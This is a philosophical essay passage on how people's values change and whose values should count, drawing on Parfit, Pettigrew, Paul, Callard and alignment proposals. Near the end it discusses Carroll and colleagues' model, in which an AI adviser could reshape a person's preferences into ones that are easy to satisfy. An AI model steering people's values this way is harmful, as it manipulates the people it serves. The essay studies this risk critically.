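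Repeated surveys also make people look more changeable than they are. Kevin Kiley and Stephen Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, found a way to separate lasting changes from temporary ones when the same people answer a question three times. They predict the third answer from the other two:

third answer = a + b × [φ × second answer + (1 − φ) × first answer]

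The constants a and b adjust for the general level of the answers and for how well earlier answers predict later ones. The important number is φ, the weight of the more recent answer. Suppose Walter answers 2 and then 4 on a five-point scale of tolerance, while his brother answers 4 and then 2. If people actively update their views and keep the changes, only the latest answer matters, so φ is 1 and Walter will probably be the more tolerant brother next time. If each brother has a settled disposition and his answers only fluctuate around it, their order does not matter. Then φ is ½, and we should expect the same third answer from both.

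Kiley and Vaisey examined answers to 183 questions from the General Social Survey, which interviewed the same Americans three times, two years apart, between 2006 and 2014. The results were mixed but better fitted the view that people's dispositions are settled. Most changes were temporary or due to measurement error. Lasting change was somewhat more common among younger people, and on questions about public behaviour and prominent issues than on those about private attitudes.

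In an experiment, random fluctuations tend to cancel out between the groups, but a real effect can still fade. Norwegian men who shared rooms with women during eight weeks of military training held more egalitarian views afterwards, but Lowe reports that no effect remained six months later. The Iraqi footballers' weekly training did last that long, which makes it more impressive, although it is a change in conduct. The Nigerian results were measured four to six weeks after the course, so they are little evidence of what the men will do in middle age.

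Kiley and Vaisey's findings also suggest that a society can become tolerant without many adults changing their minds, as people like Étienne die and people like Hannah grow up under the truce. But their survey covers fairly ordinary years in a peaceful country, when few people went through anything like a religious war or a rescue by someone they had despised. It suggests that changes like Thomas's are probably unusual, but doesn't show that they are impossible.

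### Holding a value and owning it

Deci and Ryan regard people as autonomous when they act from integrated motives. But the woman from the closed sect could show every sign of acting from integrated motives, and a psychologist who studied her for thirty years would still not know whether her obedience was her own.

Similarly, suppose that one of the footballers, Yousif, would now defend a mosque at some cost to himself. None of the experiments shows whether he endorses this change or would object to how it came about, and even a much larger effect on his conduct would not show this.

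Random assignment sharpens the old worry that values acquired by chance may not be a person's own. Yousif would not have become tolerant if his team had drawn three Christians. But the lottery determined only whom he would meet. If his Muslim teammates passed him the ball and turned up when he was ill, he has reasons to trust them that a player on another team lacks.

The Nigerian course raises a different worry, because the students didn't know that the researchers were studying how they would treat members of the other religion. Whether the influence was covert in Colburn's sense depends on whether the students' goodwill would last once they knew. Researchers could test this by telling them the purpose, waiting a few months, and repeating the games. They could also ask the men whether they were glad to have changed, and what they would say to a friend who thought they had gone soft.

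## Whose values count when a person's values change

In 1689 Thomas would have been glad to see the Dissenters' chapels closed, but in 1699 he defended one of them. Suppose he endorsed each value while he held it, and nobody had deceived or bullied him into either. Then both values were his own, and he can't decide what to do by asking which was genuine when one decision affects both periods of his life. For example, he might have promised in 1689 to pay money in 1699.

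### Parfit's Russian

The best-known example comes from *Later selves and moral principles* (Parfit, 1973), which describes a young nineteenth-century Russian who will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and means to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He signs a legal document that will give the land away automatically unless his wife agrees to revoke it, and he makes her promise never to agree, even if he asks her to. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them, she should think of him as having ceased to exist. By middle age he has lost them, and he asks her to revoke the document.

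Normally, the person who received a promise can release the person who made it. An exception is when a smoker asks a friend to promise never to give him cigarettes, however much he begs. The friend can ignore the begging because addiction clouds the smoker's judgement. The Russian's judgement is sound in middle age, but Parfit thinks the Russian's wife might still believe that her husband can't release her, because she made her promise to the young man she married and, in a sense, that man no longer exists.

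Parfit, a British philosopher, thought that people survive over time in much the way nations do. A nation continues as long as enough of its population and institutions carry over, and there is no further fact about whether it is "really" the same nation. Memories, intentions and lasting traits of character likewise hold a person's life together. Parfit called these links connectedness, and they can be strong or weak. Where they are weak, he thought we can describe one life as a series of successive selves, as historians divide England into Anglo-Saxon and medieval England. The wife may therefore feel that she has obligations to two different people.

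Beck (1989) pointed out in *Parfit and the Russians* that the theory also causes trouble for the young man. If the middle-aged husband is a different self, the young man gave away an inheritance that was going to belong to someone else. Parfit holds that one person's promise cannot bind another. Twenty years have presumably changed the wife too, so she may no longer be bound by what her younger self said. She may not even be his wife, since their marriage also rests on a promise between two people who, on this theory, no longer exist.

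Beck adds that the Russian has lost his socialism but kept most of his memories, projects and character. He therefore keeps some right to release his wife from her promise, and she keeps some obligation to refuse. This is the most plausible of Beck's points, because it gives both selves some authority without requiring that his younger self has died.

Readers who side with the wife may do so partly because they sympathize with the peasants. Suppose Thomas signed a similar document in 1689, promising part of his future profits to a fund for prosecuting Dissenters, and made his wife Margaret promise never to release him from it. Ten years later, he asks her to release him. He has lost his old ideals as completely as the Russian has, but few people would think Margaret betrays the young Thomas by agreeing. So the authority of an earlier self seems to depend partly on what he wanted and on who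 else would gain or suffer from it.

### Present values, later values, or all of them

The simplest rule is to go by the values one has when making the decision. The usual theory of rational choice uses this rule, and the young Russian followed it. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, gives a modern version of the problem. Fernando's pension scheme lets him commit irrevocably to giving a tenth of his pension to charity. He wants to do this now, but he knows that after he retires he will prefer to leave the money to his children. If only his present values matter, he should sign, even though he will later have to live with a decision he disagrees with.

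Another rule is to use the values the person will have when the decision takes effect. This seems right for Erik, who can pay £50 now for a trip to a theme park when he is ninety. He would love the rides today, but he may no longer enjoy them at ninety.

The second rule is harder to apply when the decision itself changes the person's values. Aneri has to choose between joining the police and working in conservation. She would find police work frustrating now because it leaves little room for her own decisions. But people tend to take on values that suit their jobs, so as a police officer she would probably come to care more about conformity and be content. Each career would leave her with different values, and the rule gives no way to decide which set should count.

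Pettigrew thinks it is a mistake to settle such questions by saying "I'll be glad I did it", as people often do. He compares choices by how much you would value the result of each after making it, not by whether you would then prefer it to the alternative. His example is a choice between two menus. The first starts with a pill that makes you love lemon sorbet, and love dark chocolate ice cream even more, and then you get the sorbet. The second starts with a pill that makes you hate both, though you hate the ice cream slightly less, and then you get the ice cream. You would be glad you hadn't got the sorbet after the second meal, and wish you had got the ice cream after the first. But the first menu is obviously better, because you would love what you ate.

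Pettigrew's own rule takes account of all of a person's selves. He compares a person to a corporation made up of past, present and future selves, with the present self as its chief executive. The chief executive makes the decisions but has to make them on behalf of everyone. With one past self, one present self and one future self, the rule is:

value of an option = (w₁ × past value) + (w₂ × present value) + (w₃ × expected future value)

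The three weights add up to 1. If the person isn't sure how their values will develop, they average the possibilities according to how likely they now think each one is.

### Dominance or peace

Suppose in 1694 some Anglicans ask Thomas to support a petition to repeal the Toleration Act. He has traded with Samuel for a few years and likes him, but he still slightly prefers a country where the Church of England has no rivals. If he supports the petition and it succeeds, he will lose Samuel as a partner, and he expects his values to stay much as they are. If he helps to defeat it, he thinks there is a three-in-four chance that he will come to value the peace at 10 on a ten-point scale, and a one-in-four chance that the peace will disappoint him and he will value it at 2. His expected future value for peace is therefore (¾ × 10) + (¼ × 2) = 8.

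| | Thomas in 1689 | Thomas in 1694 | Thomas in 1704 (expected) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Anglican dominance** | 9 | 6 | 6 |
| **Peace with Dissenters** | 1 | 5 | 8 |

The last column shows how much he expects to value each result if he has chosen it. The next table applies different weights to these numbers.

| Past weight | Present weight | Future weight | Dominance | Peace | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
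| 0 | 1 | 0 | 6 | 5 | Dominance |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 6 | 8 | Peace |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 6 | 6.5 | Peace |
| ⅓ | ⅓ | ⅓ | 7 | 4.7 | Dominance |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 6.3 | 6.1 | Dominance |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 6.3 | 6.4 | Peace |

In the last two rows, Thomas moves a tenth of the total weight from his present self to his future self, and the answer changes. With these numbers, peace comes out ahead whenever

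2w₃ > 8w₁ + w₂.

The young Thomas felt so strongly that any weight he gets needs four times as much future weight to balance it.

Pettigrew's answer therefore depends heavily on how he sets the weights. He follows Parfit in giving more weight to selves that are more closely connected to the present one. A self can be connected to the present one by sharing its memories and beliefs, by sharing its values, or by having made sacrifices that benefit it. In Open for Debate's summary of the book, *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2021), he accepts that these considerations don't determine exactly how much weight each self should get.

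Giving more weight to selves with similar values also has the awkward effect that the more a decision would change Thomas, the less his changed self counts in favour of it. The Thomas who would live under Anglican dominance is closer to the Thomas of 1694 than the one who would live in peace with Dissenters. If the first gets a weight of 0.6 and the second 0.5, with the present self getting the rest, dominance scores 6.3 and peace 6.1. Giving the changed self less weight is sensible if the change would corrupt him, but not if he would be learning something. The rule treats both cases the same because it measures only how far his values would move.

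Paul, a philosopher who has written extensively about such decisions, raises two further objections, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*. One is that Pettigrew treats a person's future selves like other people, even though the person deciding will become one of them. The other is that the sum works only if all the selves use the same scale. We would have to know whether the young Thomas's 9 expresses as much concern as the old Thomas's 9, or whether the young Thomas was just more excitable. Pettigrew offers a method for matching the scales, but it remains disputed whether any such method succeeds.

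The calculation also leaves out Samuel, who would lose his chapel. It adds up only what Thomas wants, so Thomas can use it, at most, to work out which choice would be better by his own past, present and future values.

### Do past values deserve any weight?

Many people would give no weight to the values Thomas held in 1689. Pettigrew quotes the philosopher Richard Brandt, who thought it would be strange for someone to base a decision partly on what they wanted ten years ago.

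One apparent counterexample is Bill, a lifelong atheist who has taken pride in facing death without religion. On his deathbed he is terrified and wants a priest. Some people feel that he shouldn't call one, which suggests that his past values still count. But Pettigrew thinks they feel this because Bill still has his old values and is tempted to act against them. He compares Bill with Brenda, another lifelong atheist, who visits the Vatican for the art, is overwhelmed by Michelangelo's *Pietà*, and comes to believe in God. A car accident on the way home leaves her dying, and she asks for a priest. Hardly anyone objects, because her values have really changed.

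Pettigrew's own argument for counting past values is based on gratitude. Roshni's grandmother worked long hours to pay for her daughter's schooling, and later gave up painting and country walks to teach Roshni. She hoped Roshni would go to university. After her death, Roshni is undecided about going, and it seems quite reasonable for her to let her grandmother's wish tip the balance. A past self can make sacrifices too. Blandine spent years practising and studying to become a musician. Two weeks ago she stopped caring about music and became devoted to physics. Her earlier self's hard work got her the university place she now wants, so Pettigrew thinks she may give some weight to that self's goal.

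This is persuasive in Blandine's case, because she would repay the debt with her own time. If the young Thomas went without comforts for years to buy his first ship, the older Thomas might owe it to him to keep the business going. But he can't repay that debt by closing Samuel's chapel, because the chapel isn't his to give. Pettigrew places a similar limit on what we can do for the dead, saying that we benefit them by bringing about things it was permissible for them to value. If Thomas gives his past self no weight on this question, peace wins as long as his future self gets more than a third of the total weight.

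### Why people may be unable to choose the change in advance

Thomas could only guess how much he would value peace in 1704. Paul doubts that people can make reliable guesses about the changes that matter most. Her 2014 book *Transformative Experience* discusses experiences that both teach a person what something is like, which she thinks nobody can learn beforehand, and change the person's central preferences. Tasting durian, a smelly fruit, does only the first, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science. Having a first child usually does both. A person who doesn't know what parenthood is like can't say how much they would value it, and having a child may change the values they would use to judge it.

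Critics reply that people can learn a lot from others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an example from Tom Dougherty, Sophie Horowitz and Paulina Sliwa, in which everyone who looks inside a mystery box has a good experience that nobody can describe. It would be rational to look. Paul answers that someone who relies on such reports isn't choosing based on what the experience would be like for them, and so doesn't choose authentically. She suggests that people can instead choose a transformative experience to find out who they would become. But this is an odd reason for having a child, and it doesn't help someone whose options would all transform them.

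Other people's reports are also less useful for judging values than for judging the box. In 1689 a Dutch merchant could have told Thomas that living beside other churches was pleasant. Thomas might have believed him but remained unmoved, taking the merchant's contentment as a sign that the Dutch had stopped caring about the truth. People who look into the box agree on what a good experience is, but Thomas and the merchant disagree about whether it is good to be at ease with error.

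Edna Ullmann-Margalit, an Israeli philosopher, wrote about the same problem before Paul did. Oxford University Press's *Transformative choice and “Big Decisions”* (2021) uses shopping to explain her view. Planning the week's groceries is a medium-sized decision, which a person can make by weighing costs and benefits. Taking one of many identical boxes of cornflakes from the shelf is a small one, with nothing to weigh. A big decision may change the values the person would use to weigh it. Ullmann-Margalit calls making such a decision "opting", and thinks it can be reasonable but not rational in the usual sense.

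In a note in *Big Decisions* (2006), Ullmann-Margalit tells of a man who hesitated to have children because he didn't want to become as boring as his friends had. He finally had a child, became boring, and was happy. He had disapproved of the preferences he would acquire, but approved of them once he had them. Ullmann-Margalit asks who is in a position to say whether he chose rightly.

She contrasts opting with converting and drifting. Someone who converts undergoes a dramatic change, as Brenda did, and Ullmann-Margalit notes that people have converted to communism and away from it as well as to religions. Someone who drifts changes through many small steps, none of which looks like a decision about who to be. (Dees's "conversion" is broader and would cover many cases of drifting.)

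Thomas became tolerant gradually, without ever having to decide whether to. He only had to decide whether to share one ship, and then another. The encyclopedia describes love in a similar way. Neither having coffee with someone nor having dinner afterwards transforms a person, but after thirty years together they may want things they could not have imagined wanting at the start.

Ullmann-Margalit recommends approaching big decisions through small, reversible steps, such as living together before marrying. A truce similarly lets enemies find out what peace is like before any of them has to value it. But small steps can also lead someone to accept what they would have refused at the start. A sect can recruit people by inviting them to supper, then for a weekend, and only much later asking them to give up their families.

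The American philosopher Agnes Callard argues that people can do more than drift into new values. They can also aspire to a value they don't yet understand. Someone who wants to appreciate wine can't yet taste what makes a good wine good, but has a vague sense that there is something to learn. This gives them what Callard calls a proleptic reason, a provisional reason that stands in for the better one they hope to acquire. They can rationally start tasting wine more carefully for that reason, even though they can't say exactly what they are aiming at. She thinks even having a child is usually part of a longer process of this kind rather than a leap into the unknown.

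Ruth's neighbour Walter, who can't make up his mind about the Catholic church, could aspire to be tolerant. He notices that Ruth is as firm a Protestant as he is but doesn't lie awake over the Catholic bells. He suspects she understands something he doesn't, and begins accepting invitations from Catholic neighbours to try to learn it. He doesn't need to estimate how much he will value tolerance in ten years, and his motive is more than curiosity about who he might become.

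Of the three accounts, Callard's is the most convincing explanation of how a person can deliberately take on a new value. But it applies only to people who suspect that they are missing something. Étienne doesn't, and in Dees's view neither side in France in 1600 wanted to value toleration. A man can also aspire to be a zealot because he admires a preacher's certainty. Callard can explain why it is reasonable for Walter to start, but Walter might still be wrong about the value he is pursuing.

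### Is there a direction to value change?

If some changes in values are improvements, we could give the improved values more authority because they are better, regardless of whether they came earlier or later. In 2004 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a way to find such improvements, which he called coherent extrapolated volition. A very powerful AI system would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had grown up further together. It would then act on the wishes that agreed, rather than on what people want now or happen to want later.

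Some of this would help Étienne. He believes that a kingdom with two religions must fall apart, and he would give up that belief if he knew how Ruth's town turned out. But he is also afraid for his neighbours' souls, and no fact about politics would relieve that fear. With a thousand years alone in a study, he might only work out a more consistent case for persecution. Thomas was converted by a war, a lost ship and a partner who paid his debts, not by thinking, and reflection in isolation might never have produced the same result.

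Yudkowsky could reply that his formula includes growing up further together, so the AI system could imagine Étienne living among Huguenots. But someone would then have to choose which shared life it should imagine. Étienne might become tolerant after ten years of trading with an honest Huguenot, or crueller after ten years in which Huguenot soldiers burn his warehouse and kill another brother, and he would know more in either case. The system could look for values that emerge from most such lives, but tolerance might not be among them, since it grew in England partly through luck.

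*Value evolution*, an essay on an internet forum, argues more generally that values change because new ones suit new circumstances, not because people reflect, so there is no reason to expect them to settle down. The essay's history is poor. For instance, it attributes the end of slavery in the northern United States to the short growing season, but commenters pointed out that most tropical colonies in the Americas had also abolished slavery before the United States did in 1865. The case for doubting that values will settle down doesn't depend on this history, though.

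One commenter defended Yudkowsky by saying that extrapolation is meant to adjust people's current values only in ways they would want if they could think everything through, not to predict their future values. This rules out aimless drift, but it makes tolerance even harder to reach. Étienne would not want friendship with heretics to soften him, and would consider it a temptation if he foresaw it.

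The essay also claims that nobody could have evidence of moral progress, because every society will think its own values are the best. Another commenter suggested imagining time travellers. A modern person in ancient Rome would be horrified by slavery, but a Roman in a modern city might mostly be surprised that people manage without it. Others replied that the Roman would also find plenty to be horrified by. Both points seem to apply to Étienne. In Ruth's town he would be surprised that the two churches coexist without violence, and horrified that so many people are, he believes, going to hell. His surprise is a sign that the townspeople have learned something he didn't know, but his horror shows only that they disagree with him.

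### Asking people which value is wiser

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, rely on people's own judgements about what counts as learning. They define a value by what a person pays attention to when choosing, provided the person sees that attention as part of living well. For example, someone picking a restaurant for a reunion with an old friend expresses a value by looking for one quiet enough for an intimate talk, but not by making sure it is open.

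In their method, a chatbot asks people about choices they have made and writes a short description of the value behind each. Participants then compare two values for a particular situation. The method defines one value as wiser than another if a person who has learned to choose by it no longer needs the other in that situation. The wiser value may clarify what was important about the old one, or balance it with something else that matters. Together, these judgements form a "moral graph", with arrows from each value to the ones people consider wiser.

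Klingefjord and colleagues decided against averaging everyone's values, because people's values differ partly with their circumstances and an average would also discard what some people have learned. They tested the method on 500 Americans with three divisive questions, including one about advice on abortion. About 89% of participants felt the process represented them well, and 89% thought the final graph was fair even if other participants hadn't voted their value the wisest. Values from people with relevant experience, such as women who had sought advice about abortion themselves, often ranked highest, although nobody had named these people as experts.

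The definition of "wiser" fits Thomas well. In 1689 he wanted to keep Dissenters weak because he feared they would betray the king. By 1699 he judged them by whether they kept their word. He could say that his new standard serves the old one's purpose better, so he no longer needs the old one. This account addresses what the young Thomas was worried about, whereas Pettigrew's sum would count how strongly he felt.

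But a convert to zealotry may say much the same. He used to care about getting along with his neighbours, he might say, and now he sees that their souls were at stake all along. A moral graph made in France in 1600 might well have had most of its arrows pointing towards religious unity. The American results show that people found the process fair, but not that the winning values were wiser. The evidence would be better if people who had lived by both values mostly agreed on which way the arrow should point, and if those who had moved in the opposite direction could not give an equally good account of what they had learned.

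### When the one who serves your values can also change them

It is harder to decide which values to serve if whoever serves them can also change them. A common mathematical model of an AI system's choices, the Markov decision process, scores each step with a fixed reward function. Micah Carroll and colleagues replaced this in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) with a whole family of reward functions, one for each set of preferences a person might have. If θ and θ′ are two such sets, the same step can get two different scores:

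R_θ(s, a, s′) ≠ R_θ′(s, a, s′)

Here s is the situation before the system acts, a is what it does, and s′ is the situation afterwards. In the model, the system's actions can also change the person's values from θ to θ′. Carroll and colleagues compared eight natural definitions of what such a system should aim for, and found that each may either allow influence that people wouldn't want or make the system too cautious to be practical.

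We can see why by imagining that Thomas had an adviser of this kind in 1689. An adviser that aimed to satisfy the values he started with would have steered him away from Samuel. One that aimed to satisfy the values he ended up with would have had a reason to give him values that were easy to satisfy. An adviser that could act only if the old and new Thomas both approved could have done very little.

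Governments face the same problem when they nudge people, for example by enrolling them in a pension scheme unless they opt out. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein think a nudge should leave people better off by their own judgment. But Paul and Sunstein, as Pettigrew explains in a later paper, have pointed out that people may approve of a nudge afterwards only because it changed their values. Pettigrew instead recommends a test based on his weighted sum. This is an improvement because it counts the earlier self's values, but someone still has to set the weights.

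In *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values*, Tzeng and Dignum (2025) argue that AI systems should adapt as people's values change, but should consider those values over the long term. They imagine an employee who cares about honesty and whose manager tells her to keep some information from a client during negotiations. She may go along with this for a few weeks without valuing honesty any less. An assistant that updated its picture of her every day would misjudge her values. This fits Kiley and Vaisey's finding that most changes in people's survey answers don't last. It suggests that an assistant should wait before concluding that someone has changed, but Tzeng and Dignum leave open whose values, and which ones, a system should put first.

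### Freezing values or following them

Freezing people's present values would protect them from manipulation and from the slow decline the young Russian feared. But it would also keep them from learning as Thomas did. People who want to freeze today's values have to assume they have nothing comparable left to learn. The proposal to define human values as evolved tendencies gives us something more stable to freeze, but it leaves out most of what Étienne and Hannah disagree about.

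Always judging by people's current values has the opposite fault, because it rewards anyone who can change what people want. If Louis XIV had succeeded in raising the Huguenots' children as contented Catholics, the children's contentment would have counted in favour of his persecution of their parents.

It seems most reasonable to let a person's later values govern their own life unless there is a particular reason not to. The later self has to live with the results and usually knows more about both sets of values. In 1699 Thomas remembered what it was like to fear Dissenters, but in 1689 he had no idea what it was like to trust one. This advantage disappears if the person can no longer remember why the old value mattered to them, or if the change was not legitimate in Ammann's sense. An earlier self can also reasonably slow a later one down. The Russian could have asked his wife to make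 him explain himself, and to wait a year, before agreeing to revoke the document.

She can still ask for an explanation. He might tell her that small plots have left peasants elsewhere hungry, and that he now wants to spend the income from the estate on schools and doctors for them. That plan serves what the young man cared about, so she could release the land without betraying him. Or he might say that socialism is for the young. She could then ask whether he would still think so if he lost the inheritance. If he wouldn't, his view depends on the inheritance, and she has good reason to keep her promise.
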